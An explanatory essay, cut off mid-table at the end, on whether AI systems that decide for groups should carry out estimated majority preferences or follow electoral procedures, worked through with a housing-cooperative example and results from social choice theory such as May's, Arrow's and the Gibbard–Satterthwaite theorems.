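# Should AI Systems Carry Out Majority Preference or Learn How Elections Work?

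## The question and the terms it uses

An automated system that makes decisions for a group can estimate what most members want and do that, or it can learn the procedures the group uses to settle disagreements and follow them. This choice comes up in small settings, such as software that divides a budget, and in large ones, such as training language models on the judgments of many people who disagree. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences or judgments into a collective decision.

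### A cooperative of 100 members

Suppose a housing cooperative has 100 members and a yearly budget for improvements. Each year, the members let a software system settle ten spending questions. Sixty members, mostly families, want the money spent on the playground, the laundry room and the parking spaces. The other 40, mostly older residents, want handrails, a working lift and better heating. The two groups take opposite sides on nearly every question.

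Under direct implementation, the system estimates what most people want and does it without a vote. It goes through survey answers and old maintenance requests, concludes that about 60 members prefer the playground to the handrails, and orders the playground. Then it does the same for the next question. If the blocs hold on all ten questions in a year, the 40 never get their way. The software is working as designed, since each decision taken alone is the one most members wanted, but a run of such decisions can add up to what political theorists have long called the tyranny of the majority.

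What a system that models elections would do depends on the cooperative's own rules. If the rules call for a simple majority vote on each question and the system only simulates that vote, the result is again ten to nothing, and the 40 are no better off. If the bylaws reserve part of the budget for accessibility, the system has to keep that money for accessibility whatever the 60 want. If the bylaws require a meeting and a ballot, the system would circulate the options, count the ballots and carry out the result, even if it had forecast a different one. At the meeting, somebody might propose doing half of the handrails now, and a dozen of the 60 might not mind.

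Researchers have already built something close to direct implementation on a small scale. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a system that designed a scheme for redistributing money in an investment game, with the goal of making the scheme popular with the players. People preferred it to the scheme human players had come up with. The researchers presented this as a method for studying such schemes and said explicitly that they were not recommending it for public life.

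### Profiles, rules and procedures

A preference profile is the full list of everyone's rankings of the options. A voting rule is a function that takes a preference profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners or a ranking. (In practice the rule gets only ballots. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, keeps the ballot profile separate from the preference profile, because voters sometimes have reason to submit rankings they do not hold.)

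The majority preference between two options is the one that more than half of the people prefer, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Miller points out that a single group that can be called "the majority" is guaranteed to exist only when there is one question with exactly two options. Across several questions, the majorities are likely to consist of different people. The cooperative is a hard case by design because the same 60 people form nearly all of its majorities.

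With three options, it can be unclear what "what most people want" means. Suppose one of the ten questions is whether to spend the money on a new roof, a bicycle shed or a delivery van, and voters don't divide into their usual blocs on it. The numbers below come from Miller's 100-voter example, with his British political parties replaced by the cooperative's three options.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
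|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | roof | shed | van |
| 20 | shed | van | roof |
| 34 | van | shed | roof |

Plurality elects the option with the most first places, so the roof wins with 46. A runoff holds a second vote between the top two when no option has a majority of first places. Here the runoff is between the roof and the van, and the van wins by 54 to 46 because the 20 shed supporters prefer it. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. The shed wins with 120 points, against 92 for the roof and 88 for the van. The shed is also the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons. Although it has the fewest first places, it beats the roof by 54 to 46 and the van by 66 to 34.

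No member changed their mind between these counts. If a direct-implementation system reports that the members want the roof, it has used plurality, even if its designers didn't notice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) builds a general framework on a similar idea. It treats a deployed AI system as a function from people's preferences to outcomes. The system can then be tested against axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a voting rule should have, such as treating all voters alike. On this view, direct implementation does have a voting rule, though probably one that the members cannot read. There is no perfect rule to replace it with, because Arrow's theorem proves that no method of ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

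An electoral procedure is a voting rule together with the rules on who votes, what goes on the ballot, when voting takes place, how people check the results and what no vote may decide. These other rules can decide an outcome by themselves. If the van is removed from the ballot above, the shed beats the roof by 54 to 46, and if the shed is removed instead, the van beats the roof by the same margin. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore choose between a shed and a van even if no member changes their opinion. A system that had learned only the voting rule would miss the ballot's effect on the outcome.

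### What "learning electoral procedures" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different achievements.

One is to reproduce a known voting rule from examples. The trainers show a model many profiles, each with the winner picked by a rule such as the Borda count, and adjust the model until it names the right winners for new profiles. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained neural networks this way. The networks picked the right winners with high accuracy but still markedly violated anonymity, the axiom that it must not matter which voter cast which ballot. If the cooperative used such a network, two members could change what it buys by swapping ballots. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned the rule or something that matches it only most of the time.

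A system might also infer which procedure a community accepts. The evidence for this is of another kind: bylaws, old quarrels, what members call fair, which defeats they put up with. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a nearby problem, that of recovering a policy maker's unstated standard from past decisions. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 1. A policy maker who adds up benefits picks the former and one who looks to the worst-off person picks the latter, so a record of such choices carries information about the standard behind them. The paper assumes that this standard is a weighted power mean,

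$$M(u; w, p) = \left(\sum_i w_i u_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $u_i$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight which that person carries. The number $p$ sets how far the standard favours the badly off: at $p = 1$ it is the weighted average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. If a learner knows the weights, the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If it has to work out the weights as well, the number grows slightly faster than the number of people itself. In a large cooperative, then, it should take far more evidence to discover whose interests a board has been counting than to discover how egalitarian the board is.

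Even a perfect answer would describe the standard of whoever made the decisions, and the 40 may have objected to that standard every year. Long use of a procedure is also weak evidence that people accept it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) attributes the prominence of majority voting partly to its simplicity. Simplicity is a reason to adopt a rule, but it hardly shows that those who keep losing under the rule agree to it. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Talmon and colleagues on automatically designing voting rules that reflect historical patterns, community satisfaction and human values. Those aims can conflict, since the historical pattern may be what dissatisfies the community.

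If we ask people directly whether a voting procedure is fair, their answers may partly reflect whether they won. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Participants rated different outcomes for satisfaction and fairness. One rule, called greedy, funded the projects with the most votes until the money ran out. Participants tended to rate its outcomes as fairer when more of their own projects had won. If a system surveyed the cooperative, it might well find that 60 members consider the present arrangement fair, but it would be hard to tell whether they approved of the procedure or were pleased to have won.

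The remaining sense is to defer to the result of a real vote. A system that does this treats the members' decision as binding and needs no model of anyone's preferences. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives one reason this difference matters. Voters determine for themselves how their preferences enter the count, whereas an AI system that interprets people's writing assigns values to their words by a process that almost nobody can inspect.

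A system can achieve one of these without the others. A network could reproduce the Borda count perfectly for a cooperative that never agreed to use it. Another system could correctly infer that the members accept a secret ballot every March, then predict the result and skip the ballot. This is roughly virtual democracy, which replaces each person's vote with a learned model's prediction of it. And a simple counting program can defer to every result without having learned anything. An argument for one of these designs may therefore not support another. Testing how well a network names winners can show whether it replicates a rule, but not whether the members consented to that rule. If members ought to have equal control over decisions, that is a reason to defer to their votes, but it doesn't justify training a network.

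### Where the preferences come from

Apart from a program that only counts ballots, all of these systems have to find out what people prefer, and they have only indirect evidence. Designers can use surveys, ratings, rankings, lists of acceptable options or free text. They can also ask for pairwise comparisons ("which of these two is better?"). This is the usual format in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, usually through a learned score called a reward model. Designers can also study past choices instead of asking people anything. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want a format that is natural for people, informative about their preferences and usable for the machine, but a format may not meet all three criteria. For example,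 asking people to sort options alphabetically would be easy for them and convenient for the software but would reveal nothing about their preferences.

People may answer the same survey differently depending on how they expect the system to combine their answers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. A person thinks an option deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. If the system takes the average, an honest 3 produces a 5 and a dishonest 0 produces a 4, which is closer to what she wants. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

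Past choices can be read in several ways. A member who always takes the stairs may dislike lifts, or may have given up on one that breaks down every month. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that many different sets of preferences fit any observed behaviour, and that behaviour gives evidence only about choices people have faced, which leaves out most emergencies. He also points out that people adapt to deprivation and come to want less. After years of losing, some of the cooperative's 40 may stop requesting handrails, and a system that learns from requests would mistake their resignation for a lack of interest.

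What is good for people is a third thing, separate from what they say and what they choose. Suppose the cooperative is considering a gym. A member tells the survey that she is in favour, but she would not join if it opened at 20 euros a month, even though joining would probably improve her health. If 60 members are like her, a majority says it wants the gym, no majority would choose to join, and there is a decent case that the gym would serve their interests. Gabriel adds a possibility in between, the preferences a person would have if informed and rational. No one can observe these directly, so a system would have to correct the preferences it does observe. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that there is always a "true" preference to correct towards, and they worry that somebody could use such corrections to get rid of inconvenient answers. Appealing to interests avoids some of these problems,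 but it lets the system (or its designers) judge what is good for the members, and it does not settle how to trade one member's good against another's.

It also matters whose preferences the system collects. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes a system that serves its operator's goals from one that takes account of everyone it affects. Software run by the cooperative's managing agent could serve the agent well and all 100 members badly. The parking spaces also affect subtenants and neighbours, so a majority of members is not the same as a majority of the people affected.

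### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement is about whether there is a majority preference to carry out. When there are two options, one nearly always exists, but the roof, the shed and the van each had a claim, and it is unclear how often real decisions look like that. Even when most people plainly want something, there is still the question of whether their number is reason enough to act, and in particular whether the 40 have any reason to accept their tenth defeat of the year. Political theorists call this a question of legitimacy. A legitimate decision is one that even those who lost have a reason to accept.

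People also disagree about whether a network that names the right winners follows the voting rule or only agrees with it on the cases tested so far. Another question is whether the cooperative's members would lose anything by not voting if a system could predict every ballot without error. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) holds that democratic procedures also change people's preferences and bring together knowledge scattered among them. If so, part of what the system would need to predict does not exist until the members meet.

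## The case for following the majority

A good argument for majority rule has to identify something that a count of votes has and a coin toss lacks. When there are only two options, most people think following the majority is obviously reasonable, and if pressed they tend to say that it is quick and settles the matter. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, considers this a lazy answer, because a coin toss would be even quicker. A coin toss does have one practical weakness, which is that the losers can hope a second toss will go their way, whereas a second count soon after the first will probably give the same result. But people who refuse to toss coins over public decisions usually object that a coin ignores the merits of the options, or that it is unfair to those who care about them.

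### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions most people would accept. The rule must produce a winner or a tie for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who cast which vote. Neutrality means the rule favours neither option, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too. Positive responsiveness means that a vote never counts against the option it supports, and that one member changing sides is enough to break a tie.

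Only majority rule meets these conditions. Suppose the cooperative splits 50–50 between the playground and the handrails, and some rule picks the playground. If all 100 members switch sides, the handrails must win by neutrality. But there are still 50 votes on each side, and by anonymity only the numbers matter, so the playground must win. No rule can do both, so a 50–50 split has to be a tie. If one member then moves from the handrails to the playground, the playground wins 51 to 49 by positive responsiveness, and it still wins if more members move the same way. The same reasoning works for the handrails, so the option with more votes always wins.

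People accept exceptions to each of these conditions. As Miller notes, shareholders' meetings deliberately give up anonymity by weighting votes by ownership, and many international organisations do so by weighting them by financial contribution. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives juries as an example of a departure from neutrality, because the presumption of innocence favours acquittal. One objection to positive responsiveness is that a single vote is a slim margin for a decision. The cooperative might require 55 votes for either option and keep talking until one gets them. But the heating stays broken while they talk, so a rule that looks even-handed helps whoever prefers to do nothing. Requiring a result for every combination of votes is hard to fault with two options, but with three or more, some combinations produce circular majorities, in which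 A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

May's theorem also covers only rules that always give the same result for the same votes, which excludes lotteries. The cooperative could draw one member's name at random for each question and follow her vote. This would treat members alike and options alike, every extra vote would raise an option's chances, and the 40 would win about four questions in ten. The rules May considered can't take account of earlier decisions either, so each of the cooperative's ten votes can meet all of his conditions while the 40 lose every time.

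### The chance of getting one's way

Suppose instead that a member has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the questions will be. The political scientist Douglas Rae found that majority rule gives her the best chance of agreeing with the outcome, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. This result, the Rae–Taylor theorem, assumes that each voter is equally likely to favour either option and that voters' preferences are independent.

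With three voters under majority rule, a member loses only if both of the others oppose her, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so she agrees with the outcome 3/4 of the time. If any change needs unanimity, then half the time she opposes the change and is certain to get her way. The other half she wants it, and it passes only if both of the others want it too, which happens a quarter of the time. Her overall chance of agreeing with the outcome is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. If one of the three is a dictator, he always agrees with the outcome and the other two agree half the time, for an average of 2/3.

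The dictator does better than 3/4, so the argument applies only to somebody who doesn't know which of the three she will be. Drawing a name at random also gives everybody 2/3, so under these assumptions each member does worse with the lottery than with majority rule. The difference shrinks as the group grows. With 101 voters, majority rule gives each of them a chance of only about 54%, because one member's vote changes the result only when the other 100 split evenly.

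Neither assumption holds for the cooperative, since its members vote in blocs and one bloc is larger. Majority rule still satisfies as many people as possible on each question, and this is true without any assumption about probabilities. Members get their way 60% of the time on average, because 60 of them always win and 40 never do.

Averages can also hide losses in less divided groups. Miller describes a case, credited to Anscombe, with five voters and three issues. Two voters win on all three issues, and the others win on just one each. The outcome matches a voter's preference in 9 of 15 instances, the most that any set of decisions could achieve, yet most voters lose on most issues. The theorem also counts every win equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) showed that when some people have more at stake, weighting votes in proportion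 to stakes gives the greatest total benefit.

### The chance of being right

Some questions have a correct answer regardless of what people want. Whether the old lift is safe is one of them, but whether a playground is better than handrails may not be. Another family of arguments for following the majority depends on there being a correct option, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption. These arguments go back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet. In 1785 he argued that if voters judge independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. The majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

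If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

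| Voters | Each right with probability 0.6, independently | Each right with probability 0.4, independently | Each right with probability 0.6 on average, all relying on one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.668 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

If voters are right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong. This could happen if voters judge a lift safe because it runs smoothly, when it runs smoothly because somebody has disconnected its safety brake.

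The last column shows what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose all the members rely on the same inspector's report, which is sound with probability 0.75 and otherwise misleading. Each member is right with probability 0.7 if the report is sound and 0.3 if it is misleading, or 0.6 overall. In a large group, the majority will almost always be right if the report is sound and wrong if it is misleading, so adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 0.75. If everyone copied one member, the majority would be only as reliable as that member.

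A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because voters who never influence each other may still have seen the same evidence. In the example, members' remaining errors are independent once the report is taken as given, but then each member is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the report is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two premises are almost never justified together, and treats the idea of infallible crowds as a reason to doubt the premises that produce it. More modest versions of the theorem, in which larger groups merely do better, are easier to defend.

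Waldron objects that the theorem is only arithmetic and would apply equally to drawing balls from an urn that holds 60 black and 40 white. He also doubts that a five-to-four majority of experts tells us much about who is right. The arithmetic partly supports him. *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, lists among the theorem's assumptions that neither answer is more likely to be correct beforehand. If that holds and each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of one is also right with probability 0.6, whether the vote was 5 to 4 or 51 to 50, because the other votes cancel out. The 0.98 figure comes from the wide majorities that such a group usually produces.

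The assumption of equal ability also matters. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, showed that if independent voters differ in reliability, the most accurate rule gives a voter who is right with probability $p$ a weight proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose one member is a lift engineer who is right with probability 0.9 and two others are right with probability 0.6. The engineer gets a weight of about 2.2 and the others about 0.4 each, so the best rule is to follow her recommendation, which is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. Anyone who defends majority rule purely for its accuracy therefore has a reason to drop it once they know who the better judges are.

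### Respect for people who disagree

Waldron's defence of majority decision in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith and for a long time, about justice as well as policy, and still need common decisions. In passages quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Waldron argues that a majority vote respects people by giving each person's view equal weight, or "equal potential decisiveness". A coin toss also treats everyone equally, but it gives nobody's view any weight. Waldron's argument does not depend on there being a correct answer or on voters being evenly matched.

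Waldron (2006) later described the problem from the point of view of a citizen who has heard the arguments, still thinks a decision is wrong, and asks why she should put up with it. If she is one of the cooperative's older residents, repeating that the playground was the better choice won't help. A neighbour could tell her that her vote counted as much as his and might have decided the question. She might accept this and still think the playground a waste of money.

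The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that an equal vote is not enough for equal respect, which also depends on how the decisions treat people. Someone whose neighbours vote year after year to leave her without a working lift could fairly say that an equal vote shows her little respect. Waldron replied that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful, and that building one answer into the procedure would favour those who already hold it. Eisgruber answered that majority rule is itself a controversial view of what equal respect requires, and that almost everybody rejects unrestricted majority rule. Waldron seems to concede later in the book that majority rule isn't neutral between views of democracy.

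Eisgruber appears to have the stronger argument about neutrality. But he finds another argument in the book powerful, that people are entitled to govern themselves by their own judgments, above all on questions of justice. This argument doesn't depend on majority rule being neutral. It supports letting the members decide, but not majority rule in particular, since it doesn't settle whether 51 votes or 67 should be enough.

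### When a machine estimates the majority

Now suppose that nobody votes, and the cooperative's software estimates that 60 members want the playground. The Rae–Taylor argument holds up best in this case, because it concerns only whether people get the outcome they want. If the estimate is correct, the members are as satisfied as they would have been after a vote.

Prediction errors matter more when the group is closely divided. Suppose the software predicts each member's preference correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and the group has 100 members. It identifies the majority about 99% of the time when the members split 60–40, but only about 64% of the time when they split 52–48.

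May's theorem applies to the software's last step. After estimating 100 preferences, the software can count them by majority rule and meet all of May's conditions. But members care about the whole process, from what they want to what they get. If the families file more maintenance requests, the software may read their preferences more accurately than those of the older residents. The outcome might then change if a parent and a pensioner exchanged preferences, which violates anonymity. And if the members are evenly split and one of them changes her mind without leaving any trace in the data, the outcome stays the same, which violates positive responsiveness.

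The jury theorem needs independent judgments, and a survey of what members want doesn't contain any judgments about whether the lift is safe. Software could try to predict those judgments, but if a single model makes all the predictions, a flaw in it can push many of them in the same wrong direction, much as the misleading report did. In the extreme case, the model repeats one judgment 101 times, and the majority of its simulated votes is exactly as reliable as that judgment. Accuracy might not be a reason to imitate voters anyway. If software could assess the lift directly and be right 99% of the time, it would be more accurate than the 101 independent members in the table, and there would be no reason, on grounds of accuracy, to ask what they think.

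Waldron's argument is about people who take part. The software can give every member's estimated view the same weight, but no member does anything that could settle the matter. One could reply that respect is owed to a person's view, however the software learns it. Eisgruber notes that voters choose from a short list and cannot state their reasons. Software that read members' letters might register more of what they think. This reply has some force if respect only means weighing views equally, but much less if people are entitled to govern themselves, because self-government requires them to act.

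Gabriel gives a more general reason for caution. He argues that studying what people already choose or believe cannot settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He considers the central task to be finding fair processes for deciding which values to build in. An estimated majority only describes what people want, so the resident who has just lost her handrails to it can still ask who agreed that an estimate should decide.

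## When there are more than two options

The arguments for following the majority mostly concern a choice between two options. One option nearly always has more support, so an instruction to do what the majority wants is clear. With three or more options, the same instruction may fit several different results or none, and it is doubtful whether there is a popular will for software to carry out.

### One set of preferences, three winners

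Suppose the cooperative's 100 members have to set the monthly charge. Option A keeps it the same, B raises it by 10 euros and C raises it by 30.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Plurality voting elects A, with 40 first-place votes. A runoff between A and C elects C by 60 to 40, because the 25 members who want a small rise prefer a large rise to none. B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 head to head.

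The members split in much the same way over the roof, the shed and the van, but this example shows more clearly how widely the counts can differ. Counting first choices ranks the options A, C, B, while head-to-head majorities rank them in exactly the reverse order, B, C, A. Software that collected only people's favourites would report that the members want no increase, when 60 of them want one and disagree only about the amount.

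Burlington, Vermont, had an election like this in 2009, which Todd and Volić describe in *BallotRank* (2026). The Republican candidate for mayor, Kurt Wright, had the most first-choice votes. The city used an instant runoff, which eliminates the last-placed candidate in each round and passes those ballots on to the voters' next choices. The Progressive, Bob Kiss, won, although the Democrat, Andy Montroll, would have beaten either of them head to head. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated first. But *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that American ranked-choice elections almost always elect the Condorcet winner.

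### Majorities that form a circle

In Burlington, one candidate could beat each of the others head-to-head. Sometimes no candidate can, and an example with three voters is enough to show this.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option the software chooses, two of the three members would have preferred the same other option. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle because a different pair makes up each majority. Condorcet described this in 1785, and it is usually called Condorcet's paradox.

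A sequence of votes can conceal the circle. If the members vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the result, and the minutes will show a majority for it in the last vote.

Miller gives an example from the US Congress in the 1950s. Representative Adam Clayton Powell regularly proposed amendments to deny federal money to states that practised racial discrimination, including one to a school aid bill. Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best, then the original bill, then no aid. Southern Democrats preferred the original bill, then no aid, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred no aid, then the amended bill, then the original bill. No bloc had a majority. With these preferences, the amendment passes and the amended bill then loses to no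 aid, even though a majority preferred the original bill to no aid.

### Arrow's theorem

One might blame pairwise voting for the circle and look for a better rule. Condorcet and his successors went through particular rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1951) instead wrote down what a good rule should do and asked which rules do it. He wanted a method for turning people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

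- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible preference profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

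Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five. Pairwise majority voting meets every one except social ordering.

One way to prove this is to track groups that can force a result. A group is decisive if the collective ranking agrees with it whenever all its members prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the whole membership is decisive. The aim is to show that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

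The first step of the proof is to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get A placed above B when everybody else wants the opposite. Let its members rank A, B, C in that order, and let everybody else put B at the top, with A and C below it in either order. The group gets A above B. Everybody prefers B to C, so B goes above C. Since the result has to be a ranking, A must be above C. But the people outside the group could rank A and C either way, and by independence, nobody's opinion of B can affect the order of those two. So the group can force A above C against any opposition. The same argument with the letters changed covers the other pairs.

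We can now divide a decisive group into two parts and assign the rankings from the three-member circle. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and everybody else ranks C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so B goes above C. If A also ends up above C, the first part has prevailed over everybody else on that pair, so it is decisive without the second. Otherwise, A must be below B, because B is above C. Only the second part prefers B to A, so it is decisive without the first.

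This proof relies mostly on Condorcet's circle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) goes further, describing Arrow's theorem as formally a generalisation of the paradox. It credits D'Antoni with proving this for rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko with extending the proof to the full theorem.

The theorem rules out any method that uses only rankings and keeps all five guarantees for every possible profile. It doesn't show that any actual group has circular majorities, or that all voting rules are equally bad. A group willing to give up one of the guarantees has many rules to choose from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all familiar ranked methods give up independence. Weakening social ordering is less promising. Allan Gibbard showed that if the result's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, the only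 rules that meet the remaining conditions give each member of some group a veto.

Collecting more than rankings is a more attractive way out. Amartya Sen thought Arrow's theorem showed that rankings carry too little information for good collective decisions. If software knew how much each outcome mattered to each member on a common scale, it could add up the numbers. Arrow thought that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's made no sense. That is probably too strict for everyday purposes, since most people would agree that a broken lift matters more to a man in a wheelchair than a dull lobby does to his neighbour. But somebody still has to decide whether one member's 7 out of 10 equals another's, and members who expect the software to add up ratings have a reason to exaggerate.

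### Voters who gain from a false ballot

Voters can exaggerate in rankings too. Suppose 15 members use the Borda count to choose a colour for the stairwell. Their rankings come from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example of the Borda count violating independence, with colours in place of letters.

| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow | white | green | grey |
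| 6 | white | green | grey | yellow |
| 8 | green | white | yellow | grey |

Green wins with 37 points to white's 36. The member in the first row prefers white to green. If she submits the ranking white, yellow, grey, green, white gains a point and green loses one, so white wins by 37 to 36. By misreporting, she gets a colour she prefers and defeats the first choice of eight of the 15 members. Independence forbids the collective order of white and green from changing here, because she ranked white above green on both ballots and nobody else changed theirs.

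Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that switching to another rule doesn't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks exactly one winner from every profile and under which at least three options can win. Any such rule either has a dictator or has some profile at which a voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

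The theorem guarantees that an opportunity for strategic voting exists, but voters may not spot it. The member who wants white would need to know roughly how the other 14 are voting. A single ballot rarely matters in a large election, although a bloc can act on an opinion poll. In the vote on the monthly charge, the 40 members who want no rise get their worst result under a runoff, a 30-euro rise. If eight of them list B first, the first-choice votes become 32 for A, 33 for B and 35 for C. A then drops out and B beats C by 65 to 35, so the rise is only 10 euros. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* reports that the method resists strategic voting fairly well in practice.

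Software that infers preferences without a ballot has the same weakness. A member who knows the software reads maintenance requests can file requests she doesn't need.

### When the issues and the election disagree

Several yes-or-no questions together also create more than two options, because people can care about the whole package. Suppose two slates of candidates running for the cooperative's board, X and Y, take opposite positions on three issues. Five members side with X or Y on each issue as follows.

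| Member | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Slate closer to the member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Slate Y has the majority position on every issue, by 3 to 2 each time. But members 1, 2 and 3 each agree with slate X on two of the three issues. If each member votes for the slate she agrees with more often, X wins the election by 3 to 2, although a majority rejects each of its positions. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, which Rae and Daudt named after a Russian critic of political parties. Anscombe's example, where most voters lose on most issues, has the same pattern of opinions.

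A direct-implementation system that took the issues one by one would enact Y's position on all three. Miller explains why this produces a cycle. Suppose the system starts with X's whole platform and switches to Y's position on issue 1, then issue 2, then issue 3. A majority supports each change, but the result is Y's whole platform, and a majority would rather return to X's.

The paradox depends on how much each issue matters to people. If member 1 cared more about issue 3 than about the other two together, she would vote for Y, and the election result would match the issue-by-issue results. Differences in how much people care can also create a conflict that separate counts don't show. In Miller's example, two of three voters favour each of two projects, yet a majority would prefer doing neither to doing both. One voter likes both projects. The second likes only the first project, and the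 third likes only the second, but each dislikes the other project more than they like their own. The value of one project can also depend on another, for instance if a bicycle shed is useless until somebody widens the gate. If each of the cooperative's ten yearly questions has two answers, there are 1,024 possible packages, which is too many to ask members to rank in a survey.

It isn't obvious which result should count as the majority's. Separate counts show what most people think about each question. An election lets members weigh the questions against one another, but only by choosing between packages of positions someone else put together.

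### Riker's case against a popular will

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker combined these results into an argument against what he called populism, the view that a vote reveals the will of the people and that governments should therefore carry out that will.

Riker starts from the fact that the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules. Arrow's theorem suggests that no rule is so clearly right that its winner is the real one. Voters can also manipulate results by misreporting their preferences, and politicians can do so by controlling the agenda or raising a new issue to split a majority. Since nobody can observe true preferences, nobody can tell which results were manipulated. Some results may well match what people want, but we can't know which, so Riker thought that results in general should not count as a popular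 will. He still valued elections because they let voters remove officials, which doesn't require a popular will.

If Riker is right, his argument weakens the case for direct implementation more than the case for elections. An election can still be worth holding as a way to dismiss a bad board, but software built to do what people want has no second purpose to justify it. Some of Riker's critics replied that his argument also undermines his own defense of elections. If results are as arbitrary as he claims, then voters also remove officials arbitrarily, and a competent board is as likely to be dismissed as a bad one.

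### How often majorities form circles

How seriously to take Riker depends partly on how common these problems are. If every possible ranking is equally likely, Miller calculates a 5.6% chance that three voters ranking three options will produce no Condorcet winner (12 of the 216 possible profiles). With very many voters, the chance rises to about 8.8% for three options, about half for 11 and about 85% for 50. But real voters don't rank options at random, and Miller calls this calculation a worst case.

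Riker and others also looked for cycles in real votes. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists reports of cycles in votes on a US farm spending act in 1953 and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Researchers usually have to reconstruct them, because roll-call votes don't record full rankings. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's examples, disputed many of them, including well-known ones, and concluded that harmful cycles are rare.

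Ranked ballots give better evidence, since anyone with the ballots can count every pair. Todd and Volić did this for four collections.

| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 |
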